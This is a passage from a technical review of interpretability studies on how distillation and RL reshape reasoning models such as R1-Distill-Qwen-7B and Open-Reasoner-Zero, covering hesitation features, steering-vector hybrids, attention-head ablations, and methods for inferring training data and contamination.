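- 4,812 output features, which have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most
- 811 template features, for which at least 80% of the strongest examples fall at one fixed position of the prompt format

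These 5,623 features are about 2.5% of the total. The team tried removing them from the full adapters and also tried adding only these features to the hybrid.

| Features present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| All except the output group | 1.5 |
| All except both groups | 0.5 |
| Hybrid with the template group only | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with the output group only | 1.5 |
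| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

With both groups removed, the average response also shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens, and uses of "wait" fell from about 43 per response to about two.

The results in the first half of the table are nearly true by definition, because the team chose the output features for promoting these words. They admit it's no surprise that the model needs them to write "wait". The additions are more informative. If the two groups worked independently, adding both to the hybrid should give a rate of about 1.7, but the actual rate was 8.2. One would expect this if the template features switch on the output features, as in the graph. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

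A rate of 8.2 is well above the full adapters' 5.5, so the two groups alone make the model hesitate too much. When the team added about 5,000 more features that are active just before hesitation words, the rate returned to normal and response length didn't change. They think these features give the model more variety in how it continues.

#### Shorter answers at little cost

Removing the hesitation features cut the length of responses by more than half on all four tests. On the AMC, for example, they went from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens. Accuracy didn't change on the AMC, MATH500 or GPQA Diamond. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, it fell from 26% to 20%. The team ran each of the 30 problems ten times, so the model produced about 18 fewer correct solutions out of 300, a drop of almost a quarter.

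Much of the text that follows a "wait" seems to be unnecessary on easier problems, but some of it is probably needed on hard ones, where a first attempt is more likely to be wrong. It's also possible that any damage to the network lowers accuracy more on the AIME problems. Checking whether the model had originally found the lost solutions after a "wait" would help distinguish between these explanations.

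#### The test on the real distilled model

All these results come from the rebuilt network, and the actual R1-Distill-Qwen-7B might work differently. It has no adapter features to remove. But in the rebuilt network, deleting a feature is the same as adding a second one that is active at the same time and points the opposite way, and that can also be done to the real model. The team added such opposites to the output of its MLPs at half strength:

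$$\text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x) \;-\; 0.5 \sum_{k \in S} a_k(x)\, d_k$$

where $S$ is the set of hesitation features, $a_k(x)$ the activity of feature $k$, and $d_k$ its decoder vector. At full strength, the text became incoherent. The team suspect that this is because the features were reading activations slightly different from those they had been trained on. At half strength, the responses got shorter and accuracy fell a little more than it had in the rebuilt network.

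This is important support because it shows that the directions found with the adapters also influence the model people actually use. It doesn't confirm the finer details, such as the template features activating the output features. Zhu and colleagues' reflection vector had already shortened this model's answers, so that effect isn't unique to this intervention. The adapter team acknowledge that other methods shorten responses more efficiently, and they value theirs for what it reveals about the training. The Hugging Face account nathu0 hosts adapters at several levels of sparsity and the training traces, so other researchers can try further interventions more easily.

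### What the adapters can't explain

An MLP's output can change without the model learning a new computation. Suppose the base MLP outputs (2, 0) whenever a certain idea comes up, and the distilled model's MLP outputs (2.4, 0). The adapter needs a feature that adds (0.4, 0), even though the distilled model has only learned to express the same idea more strongly. A small rotation of the output would also require a feature. The paper mentions this problem, and it could account for many of the features that look like ordinary language.

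The features may read information that was already in the base model, or information that is new. To investigate, the team fed them activations from the real models. The features were active on mostly the same tokens as in the rebuilt network when given the distilled model's activations, but the overlap was clearly smaller with the base model's. Some of what the features respond to must therefore be absent from the base model or stored differently in it. Part of that difference could come from the changed attention layers.

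The largest gap in what the adapters explain is the attention layers. The rebuilt network takes these unaltered from the distilled model, so the adapters can't show how distillation changed them. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) looked for attention heads that became important through distillation. It traced which heads and MLPs mattered for the typical openings of each model's answers to AIME and AMC problems, and called a head "emergent" if it mattered in the distilled model but not in the base. All of the base model's MLPs and about two thirds of its heads stayed important after distillation, and a substantial number of other heads were emergent.

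They then turned off between five and ten heads at a time. These are the percentages of problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved:

| Heads turned off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Heads important only in the base | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads important for trivia questions | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

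Turning off the supposedly essential heads left the model equal or better on three of the four tests. The gains on AIME 2024 probably appear because the baseline in the first row was low by chance, since DeepSeek measured 55.5% for the intact model. In the 1.5B model, turning off the emergent heads lowered all four scores, for example from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025. But turning off the trivia heads reduced every score to zero, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a head is involved in reasoning. Because Park and colleagues searched for heads using openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", they may have found heads that set the tone of an answer rather than heads that help solve the problem.

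The changes to attention may also differ between pairs of base and reasoning models. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes attention heads that focus on a few sentences of a trace. In a 14B Qwen reasoning model, these heads gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as they did in the base model reading the same traces. The same comparison for R1-Distill-Llama-8B found no difference.

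## Steering the base model to imitate its distilled or RL-trained version

The adapter team added thousands of features to imitate the distilled model's hesitation in a network. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a reasoning model's accuracy with only a few vectors. They left the base model's weights unchanged, added one of the vectors to its activations at selected moments, and measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed.

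They did this for nine pairs of models. Four are R1-Distill pairs (1.5B, 8B, 14B and 32B). Another four each combine a general Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5B to 32B, with the Open-Reasoner-Zero model that Hu and colleagues trained from it using only RL. The ninth is Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, which was trained with both SFT and RL.

### Building the hybrid model

The method starts by listing the kinds of steps a reasoning model takes. The team averaged the model's activations over each sentence of its traces and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, with 5 to 50 features instead of the usual tens of thousands. Only three features can be active for any sentence, so the autoencoder has to sort sentences into a few broad groups. OpenAI's o4-mini then read examples from each group and wrote a title and description for each group.

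The ten categories for the smallest Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Arithmetic Computation", "Answer Declarations" and "Action Step Specification". They also include "Legal Findings and Conclusions", probably because the traces came from a broad exam-style test that covered more than mathematics.

Next, the team looked for a vector in the base model that would produce each kind of step:

1. The reasoning model answered 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with at most 2,048 tokens per trace.
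2. The base model read these traces. The team marked every token where the base model's first choice differed from what the reasoning model had written.
3. The autoencoder assigned each marked token to a category, based on the reasoning model's activation there.
4. The team trained one vector per category, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the reasoning model's actual token more likely.

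If $h$ is the base model's activation, $c$ the category and $V_c$ its vector, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha(h, c)\,V_c$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength that the small network sets. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the steered base model gives to the reasoning model's token. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.7.

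Unlike the difference-of-means vectors in the backtracking experiments, these vectors are optimised directly for their effect on the output, so they can produce that effect through any mechanism in the later layers.

In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two predict different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid adds that category's vector. Otherwise, the base model continues without steering. Venhoff and colleagues call the vectors the reasoning mechanisms and the rule for choosing among them the heuristics. If the hybrid matches the reasoning model, they infer that the base model already had the mechanisms and that training taught it when to use them.

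In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest possible value of $|a| + |b| + |c|$ for a quadratic $ax^2 + bx + c$ that stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B failed on its own. With vectors trained to imitate Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$, $c = 1$, and gave the correct answer, 17. The steering applied to about 12% of the tokens. So steering can lead the base model to doubt an answer and look for a better one without changing its weights, although here the model found 17 by trying values and didn't prove that no larger value is possible.

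### How much of the gap the hybrids closed

Gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's gain:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.4%, its hybrid 78.4% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 97.6%. The hybrid recovered about 32% of the 28.2-point gap between the other two models.

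That is a good result for a distilled model. On average, the hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained pairs and only 11% for the four R1-Distill pairs. The 76% covers all three tests, but the 11% seems to cover only GSM8K and MATH500. Including the third test, 1,000 other problems from the MATH collection, lowers the R1-Distill average to about 8.5%.

Some of the choices behind these figures favour the hybrids. The vectors varied noticeably between training runs, so the team trained three sets for each pair and kept the one that recovered most on 788 separate questions. They did this for both kinds of model, so it can't explain the difference between them.

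The second piece of evidence is the training loss, which fell much lower for the purely RL-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues describe the two findings as independent, but both depend on the same vectors, so a weakness in the vectors would affect both.

The losses are also hard to compare because some text is harder to predict, even for an ideal model. Suppose a sentence in a distilled model's trace is equally likely to begin with "Hmm", "Wait" or "Okay". The best possible average loss for that word is log 3, or about 1.1. For the result of an addition, it is close to zero. The R1-Distill models write in a conversational tone that Open-Reasoner-Zero mostly lacks, so their traces probably contain more words that even an ideal model couldn't predict reliably.

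The base models also needed less steering to imitate the RL-trained models than the distilled ones. The hybrids steered 5–12% of tokens for the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs and 12–24% for the R1-Distill pairs. This suggests that RL changed the text less at each step, which may be why a few vectors could reproduce so much of its effect.

### The first version drew a different conclusion

The first version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper, released in October 2025, covered only the four R1-Distill pairs and QwQ-32B. They concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms before reasoning training, which then teaches them to use those mechanisms at the right time. They wrote that distillation, too, "may primarily be teaching smaller models *when* to deploy various reasoning strategies". In the final version, they conclude nearly the opposite about the same four distilled models.

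The results below are from that first version.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K: base → hybrid → reasoning model | Gap recovered | MATH500: base → hybrid → reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8 → 80.8 → 80.8 | 0% | 66.2 → 68.4 → 78.6 | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8 → 63.4 → 83.4 | 56% | 27.8 → 29.6 → 79.8 | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8 → 93.0 → 94.2 | 65% | 59.1 → 74.6 → 85.7 | 58% |
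| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6 → 94.4 → 94.8 | 82% | 59.4 → 74.6 → 86.0 | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6 → 94.8 → 96.4 | 58% | 63.4 → 84.4 → 86.4 | 91% |

The table shows that the measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. The 82% for the 32B distilled model represents 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. In the first row, the distilled model and the hybrid both scored below the base model on GSM8K by the same amount. The formula would count this as a perfect recovery, but the team entered it as zero. Qwen2.5-32B also appears twice on MATH500, with scores four points apart.

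On MATH500, the two smaller models recovered much less than the larger ones, and the team suggested that small models have less clean steering directions. But the final results indicate that size is unlikely to explain the distilled models' low recovery, because the RL-trained pairs average 76% even though two of the four have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

#### What the ablations showed

The first version's hybrids also used a "bias vector", which the team trained on randomly chosen passages of reasoning to capture general habits such as writing in the first person. To measure what each part contributed, they replaced one part of the QwQ-32B hybrid at a time and tested the result on MATH500. The last column is calculated from the scores.

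| Hybrid | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |

A single vector for the general style of reasoning therefore provided 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right category added 6.6 points (33 of 500 problems) over choosing one at random. The effect is real, but it only weakly supports the title's claim that reasoning models learn *when* to reason. The random choice also changed which kind of step the hybrid encouraged, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing.

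The reasoning model also had more influence in the first version. The hybrid tried each vector at several strengths, and for the smaller models also over several stretches of text, for up to 50 combinations. It then kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so part of the gain could have come from this selection. In the final version, a small network sets the strength from the base model's activation, which is a better test of what the base model can do.

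#### How the claim about distillation grew

The conclusion about distillation became stronger in stages. An intermediate abstract on the website of ICML, which accepted the paper, compares five RL-trained models with four distilled ones and concludes that distillation "affects the mechanisms themselves". The final abstract moves QwQ-32B into its own "mixed" class and says that distillation installs new mechanisms. The lay summary says that imitation taught the models "genuinely new skills".

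Reclassifying QwQ-32B was reasonable, since Qwen lists SFT as part of its training. But QwQ doesn't fit the conclusion well. If SFT on long reasoning traces installs mechanisms that steering can't reproduce, QwQ should be hard to imitate too, but in the first version its hybrid recovered 91% of the gap on MATH500, more than any distilled model's hybrid did. Qwen hasn't published the SFT data, so QwQ may have learned much less from SFT than the R1-Distill models did.

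### Whether low recovery means new mechanisms

The hybrids' success with RL-trained models is direct evidence, because steering made the base models solve problems they had failed. The conclusion about distillation is less certain because it rests on a failure, which could have many causes. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may fit the distilled models badly, and several details make this a serious possibility.

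#### A prompt closes more of the gap than the vectors do

In the final version, the base models receive only an instruction to answer the question, the question, and "A:". The team chose this so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. In the first version, the prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning step by step, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.6% on GSM8K, compared with 69.4% in the final version.

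By the same formula, changing the prompt would recover 23.2 of the 28.2 points between the base model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, or about 82%. This figure is only approximate because other settings also changed between the two versions. The vectors trained on the distilled model recovered 32%. Qwen2.5-32B evidently has the mechanisms it needs for most GSM8K problems, so the vectors' low recovery on this test can't be a sign that those mechanisms are missing.

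The prompt also matters for the RL-trained pairs. The same base model has scored from 10.8% to 63.4% on MATH500, depending on the evaluator and the prompt. Some of the 76% may therefore come from getting the base model to write out its working and finish with a clear answer. Reporting each hybrid's score next to that of a well-prompted base model would show how much of the 76% remains.

#### The categories and traces may suit RL-trained models better

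The list of categories seems to work poorly for some distilled models. In the 14B hybrid on MATH500, 82% of the steered tokens fell under "Problem Restatement" and another 17% under "Metacognitive Markers". Restatements are unlikely to make up four fifths of the places where a mathematics solution needs help. The autoencoder may have grouped very different steps together, and a single vector can't work for all of them. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the most common category, "Performing Calculations", covered only 37% of the steered tokens, so its vectors could specialise more.

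The limit of 2,048 tokens is another likely disadvantage. DeepSeek's mathematics samples averaged about three times that length. The questions here were probably easier than DeepSeek's, but many of the distilled models' traces must still have been cut off. Vectors trained on these truncated traces would be based on a lot of restating and planning, and relatively little of the checking and backtracking that come later. The RL-trained models write more directly, so the limit probably removed less of their reasoning.

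Finally, each hybrid adds one fixed direction per category at one layer. Suppose the base model has a mechanism for checking a result, but using it requires changes at both layer 12 and layer 20. No single vector at layer 12 would activate it. DeepSeek's training changed every layer, and its effect could be too complicated for 15 vectors to reproduce even if it mostly relies on mechanisms the base model already had.

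Ablations on the distilled pairs could help separate these explanations, but the team ran them only on RL-trained pairs. For example, if random vectors did as well as the trained ones for a distilled model, the trained vectors evidently captured very little. The natural next step would be a more flexible intervention, with vectors at several layers or for more categories. If recovery then rose quickly, the mechanisms were probably already in the base model.

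#### Only one comparison has the same base model

The averages compare models that differ in their base model as well as their training. The distilled models start from a mathematics-specialised Qwen, a Llama and two general Qwens, while all the RL-trained ones start from general Qwens. At 1.5B, DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Hu and colleagues from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. The distilled and RL-trained models share a base only at 32B.

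That makes the 32B comparison the most informative, although the two models also trained on different problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from text generated by a much larger model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B learned from its own attempts. A difference between the two hybrids could come from the training method, the teacher or the data.

### Repurposed directions and new mechanisms in the same Llama pair

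Ward and colleagues found a repurposed direction in the same 8B Llama pair, which seems to contradict the conclusion that distillation installs new mechanisms. In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues cited Ward and colleagues' work both as one of several rival hypotheses about reasoning training and as early support for their own view.

An invented example shows how both conclusions could be true of one network. Let $x$ be the strength of the backtracking direction in an activation, and let a later layer turn it into a score $z$ for changing course. In the base model, the later layer ignores the direction:

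$$z_{\text{base}} = 0 \cdot x - 2 \qquad\qquad z_{\text{distilled}} = 3x - 2$$

At $x = 1$, the base model's score is −2 and the distilled model's is 1, which the sigmoid function used for the probes converts to probabilities of about 12% and 73%. If steering raises $x$ to 2, the probability rises to 98% in the distilled model and stays at 12% in the base model. The direction is identical in both models, so training has reused an existing representation. But the base model doesn't respond to it, so the connection that turns the direction into backtracking is new.

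Whether this counts as a new mechanism depends on the definition. Ward and colleagues ask whether the base model already represents something that the distilled model later uses, while Venhoff and colleagues ask whether a vector can make the base model perform the behaviour. In the example, the base model has the representation, but a vector cannot make it perform the behaviour. The template and hesitation features in the 7B Qwen adapters suggest something similar, with new parts responding to information the base model already computes.

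The missing connection in the example would explain why Ward's vector fails in the base model, but not why every vector should fail there. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors don't have to follow the backtracking direction. An optimised vector could, for instance, raise the probability of "wait" directly.

The two studies also measured different things: Ward and colleagues counted hesitation words, while the hybrid study measured accuracy in mathematics. On MATH500, the three most common categories among the Llama hybrid's steered tokens were restating the question (23%) and two kinds of calculation (19% and 18%), so its low recovery may have little to do with backtracking. The papers conflict mainly in their broadest claims, where one says that models don't learn new capabilities from scratch and the other says that imitation taught them new skills.

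Researchers could test the account in the example by running the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, passing the result to the remaining layers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and checking whether the combined model backtracks where the distilled model does. If it did, the base model would already compute the signal, and training would have added the response to it. If it backtracked only under steering, training must also have changed how the early layers produce the signal. The mismatch between the two parts might damage the text, as it did when the adapter team mixed MLPs and attention from different models, so the reverse combination would be a useful control.

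### RL and distillation on Qwen2.5-32B

DeepSeek made its own comparison of the two methods on a shared base. As well as the distilled model, it trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Test | RL alone | Distillation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 |
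| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% | 23.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 |

DeepSeek concludes that small models improve more from distillation from a strong teacher than from direct RL training, and that distillation takes much less compute. It adds that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

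The scores alone can't show whether distillation gave the model new mechanisms or better use of old ones. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. RL training only in the mode without a trace raised accuracy, but largely because behaviour from the other mode began to appear there. The paper recommends asking separately whether training adds a capability and whether it changes how the model accesses one it already has.

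However, the comparison makes the claim about new mechanisms harder to support. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, then Qwen2.5-32B already contained nearly everything it needed to score 91.6% on MATH-500. The distilled model may have new mechanisms, but it scored only 2.7 points higher, which hardly requires them. Competition problems at the level of AIME would be a better test, because distillation did far better than RL on them, but the hybrid study didn't include AIME.

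The majority vote on AIME is weak evidence that distillation adds something new, because the RL model's most common answers across 64 attempts per problem were right less often than a single answer from the distilled model. A stricter test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions on pass@k when k is large, which suggests that RL mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Measuring pass@k on AIME for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B would show whether the distilled model can solve problems that its base almost never does.

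#### How general the contrast is

Other research gives mixed evidence on whether RL reuses what the base model already has while SFT creates something new. According to the same survey, Park and colleagues found that GRPO, the RL method DeepSeek used, brings far fewer new attention heads into use than SFT and distillation. This agrees with the hybrid results, although turning off the new heads in the 7B distilled model did little harm. The survey also mentions evidence that RL-trained models can produce solutions absent from the base model.

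*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which a model learned individual facts through SFT and was then rewarded through RL for connecting them. Afterwards, the model could answer questions that required chains of four or five facts, longer than those it had trained on. The paper concludes that RL can produce new abilities when the reward reflects the individual steps and the model already knows the parts. Learning to combine existing parts could count as a new ability or as reuse of old ones, so the same problem of definition arises here too.

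Researchers also disagree about SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, cites several studies suggesting that SFT mainly changes a model's behaviour and doesn't create new reasoning abilities. It also names the base model as an important influence on how well SFT generalises.

DeepSeek's smaller experiments show the same influence for RL. Its early attempts with 7B and 16B models brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. RL later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this base because it came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data couldn't have included traces from one. RL can therefore bring out long reasoning in a model that has never seen such traces,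 but apparently not in every model of that size.

A further experiment could separate the effect of the training method from that of the teacher. Researchers could have Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B write solutions and fine-tune a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on them with SFT alone. The student would learn by imitation, as the R1-Distill models did, but from a teacher trained with RL from the same base model. If steering recovered about as much of the student's gain as of the teacher's, imitation itself wouldn't explain the low figures, and R1's text would be the more likely cause. If recovery fell to around 11%, SFT would be changing the network in ways these vectors can't reproduce, even when the teacher's own gain came mostly from mechanisms in the base model.

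## What cannot be concluded without the training data

Much of what researchers have found by intervening on the released weights holds regardless of what DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples contain. Adding the backtracking direction to R1-Distill-Llama-8B produces more hesitation words, and suppressing the hesitation features in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shortens its answers. Anyone can repeat these experiments on the same weights. Comparisons with the base model are also sound if they attribute differences only to DeepSeek's training run as a whole. The missing data become a problem when researchers ask which part of that run caused a difference.

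### Tracing a feature to the examples that taught it

One adapter feature in the 7B Qwen model is active on "he/him", and its top passages include a programming puzzle about printing pronouns. The adapter team took those passages from traces by QwQ-32B, so they show only where the two models' MLPs differ on text from another model, not whether a similar puzzle in DeepSeek's data taught the model the feature. To find the cause, a researcher would have to leave out the suspected samples, repeat the training, and check whether the feature still appears.

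Without the samples, outsiders have to work backwards from the weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, give DeepSeek-R1 and its base as an example of a model whose weights are public and whose data aren't. Their method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for a set of examples $B$ that would push the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's:

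$$\text{score}(B) = \sum_{x \in B} g(x) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and $g(x)$ is the weight update that training on example $x$ would produce. SELECT adds examples one at a time, accounting for those already chosen, because the highest-scoring examples are often near-copies of each other.

In one test, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 web passages, then used SELECT to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages as a replacement. Training on the selected passages gave a perplexity of 2.30 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the original data. But the selected passages were hardly more similar to the originals than random ones were (a distance of 1.329 against 1.331). SELECT therefore found text that worked nearly as well as the original data, but it didn't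 recover that data.

Different datasets can also produce the same change in weights. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by (4, 2). Two samples that each change them by (2, 1) would do this, and so would one sample that changes them by (4, 0) and another that changes them by (0, 2). Real training is more complicated because each step depends on the earlier ones, but the difference in weights still doesn't identify a single dataset. The test passages were also at most 64 tokens long, while DeepSeek's samples average more than 80 times that length.

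The topics of the training data are easier to recover. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a base model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and list the tokens whose scores fine-tuning most often raises. They tried this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. The list pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. It included "chocolate", for example, because the model had been trained to believe that reward models favour recipes with chocolate. For an R1-Distill model, such a list might reveal that chemistry terms had become more likely, but not which samples contained them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words. So far they have demonstrated it only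 on changes they made themselves.

Models can also repeat parts of their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) prompts models with the special markers of their chat format and finds that many outputs are identical or very close to real training samples. It confirms matches by searching the complete training set, so it studies OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose data are public. The same prompts may well extract real samples from the R1-Distill models, but outsiders could not tell a remembered sample from new text in the same style.

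### Imitation or generalisation

When a distilled model gets stuck on a problem and switches to a better method, it may have learned a general habit of doing so, or it may be repeating a switch from a training trace for a nearly identical problem. A researcher with the training data could find the most similar samples and compare them with the model's output.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, approach the question without the data. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer problems from AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, then gave its answers to the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. For each sentence of $n$ tokens, they computed how likely each model found it:

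$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

A sentence's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a sentence of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. A sentence is called a teacher sentence if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the original student does. It is called a boosted sentence if the teacher and the original student give it similar probabilities but the distilled model gives it a clearly different one, usually higher.

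These two kinds together made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Teacher sentences were more common in correct answers, and boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the distilled model still behaves like its teacher in new situations, rather than reverting to how it behaved before distillation.

The result is good evidence that the model writes things its teacher would write and the original student probably wouldn't. But Liu and colleagues have to assume that the situations are new to the model. This is reasonable for AIME 2024, because DeepSeek took its mathematics problems from competitions held before 2023, but harder to check for GPQA's science questions. Their categories also don't separate copying from generalising. A sentence counts as a teacher sentence whether the model repeats it almost word for word from a training trace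 or composes it by applying a general rule it learned from the teacher.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) has a similar limit, because its method can identify whose text a model learned from but can't recover the individual traces. The method compares the probability a distilled model assigns to a candidate teacher's text with the probability its base model assigns to the same text. With the true base models as references, it identifies the right teacher for the R1-Distill models even though the prompts and filters are unknown. "The right teacher" must mean the finished R1 here, since DeepSeek hasn't released the checkpoint that generated the samples.

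It is also impossible to tell from the models' scores how many different problems DeepSeek used. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the OpenThoughts project, which builds public training sets, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 31,600 science samples. With duplicate questions removed, the average score was 35.0% with one answer per question and 36.2% with 16. A model could therefore reach about the same accuracy from many problems or from many solutions to fewer problems, although it might memorise more from one kind of data than from the other.

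### Separating the reasoning samples from the rest

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature that exists only in the distilled model and is active when the model works out what the user wants. The feature could have come from either the mathematics traces or the general samples, because DeepSeek wanted both to begin by working out what was being asked. The model was trained on both in the same run, so one can't tell from the weights alone which was responsible.

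A researcher with the data could train the base model separately on all the samples, only the reasoning samples, and only the rest. If a feature appeared only when the training included reasoning samples, that would be much stronger evidence that it is about reasoning. This matters for several earlier results, including the crosscoders' distilled-only features and the adapters' general language features.

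Most public datasets don't help with this question. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists eight open training sets, and only one, AM, includes samples that aren't about reasoning. Training separately on AM's reasoning and general samples would be the closest available test. However, it would measure the effect of AM's general samples, not DeepSeek's, which were partly written to special instructions about how the thinking should look.

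### Ruling out test problems

If a distilled model was trained on a test problem, its correct answer may come partly from memorization. DeepSeek's filter for test questions can't rule this out, because it misses paraphrases.

Evidence from open datasets suggests that test problems in the training data are a realistic concern. According to Zhang, Deng and colleagues, the developers of only two of the eight projects, Light-R1 and LIMO, say they properly checked their data against the common tests. Light-R1's developers found some MATH500 problems in several of the other datasets, including OpenThoughts and Open-R1, which was possible only because the data were public.

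When training data is closed, the usual tool is membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) tested this on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained on R1's traces. Its method distinguished the traces used in training from other traces for the same questions with an AUC of 0.97, compared with about 0.69 for the best method based on the model's loss.

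That is impressive, but it requires the candidate traces. Outsiders have the MATH500 problems but not the traces that DeepSeek's checkpoint might have written for them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) defines a task that better fits this situation, determining whether a question was in the distillation data, and calls the area underexplored.

RL after SFT can make benchmark contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when models trained on test problems with SFT were trained further with RL, every detection method tested became less accurate, although the models still benefited from the leaked problems. Contamination should therefore be easier to detect in the R1-Distill models, because DeepSeek stopped after SFT, than in the models other developers have since trained from them with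 RL.

The simplest remedy is to use newer tests. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released the models, so neither DeepSeek's data nor the base models' data can contain it. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 38.0% on AIME 2025. The drop is probably due to harder problems in 2025 rather than leaked problems from 2024, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also fell, from 15.0% to 8.0%, as did all but one of the other models in the comparison.

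### The teacher's habits and the filter's selection

DeepSeek kept only the responses it judged correct, so the distilled models saw a selected part of their teacher's behaviour. The following numbers are hypothetical. A teacher writes 100 traces, of which 60 are correct. It backtracks in 50% of the correct traces and 80% of the incorrect ones:

| Traces | Number | With backtracking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
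| Correct | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Incorrect | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The student trains only on the 60 correct traces, half of which contain backtracking. If it later backtracks in half of its own traces, it has exactly matched the rate in its training data. Someone who compared it with the teacher's overall rate of 62% would wrongly conclude that small models learn backtracking imperfectly.

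The size of the error depends on how often the teacher succeeds. If $q$ is the share of correct traces, the teacher's overall rate is

$$0.5\,q + 0.8\,(1 - q)$$

The teacher backtracks in 53% of its traces if its success rate is 90%, which is close to the rate in the student's training data, and in 74% if its success rate is 20%. DeepSeek hasn't published the success rate or the number of attempts per problem, so nobody outside the company can make this correction.

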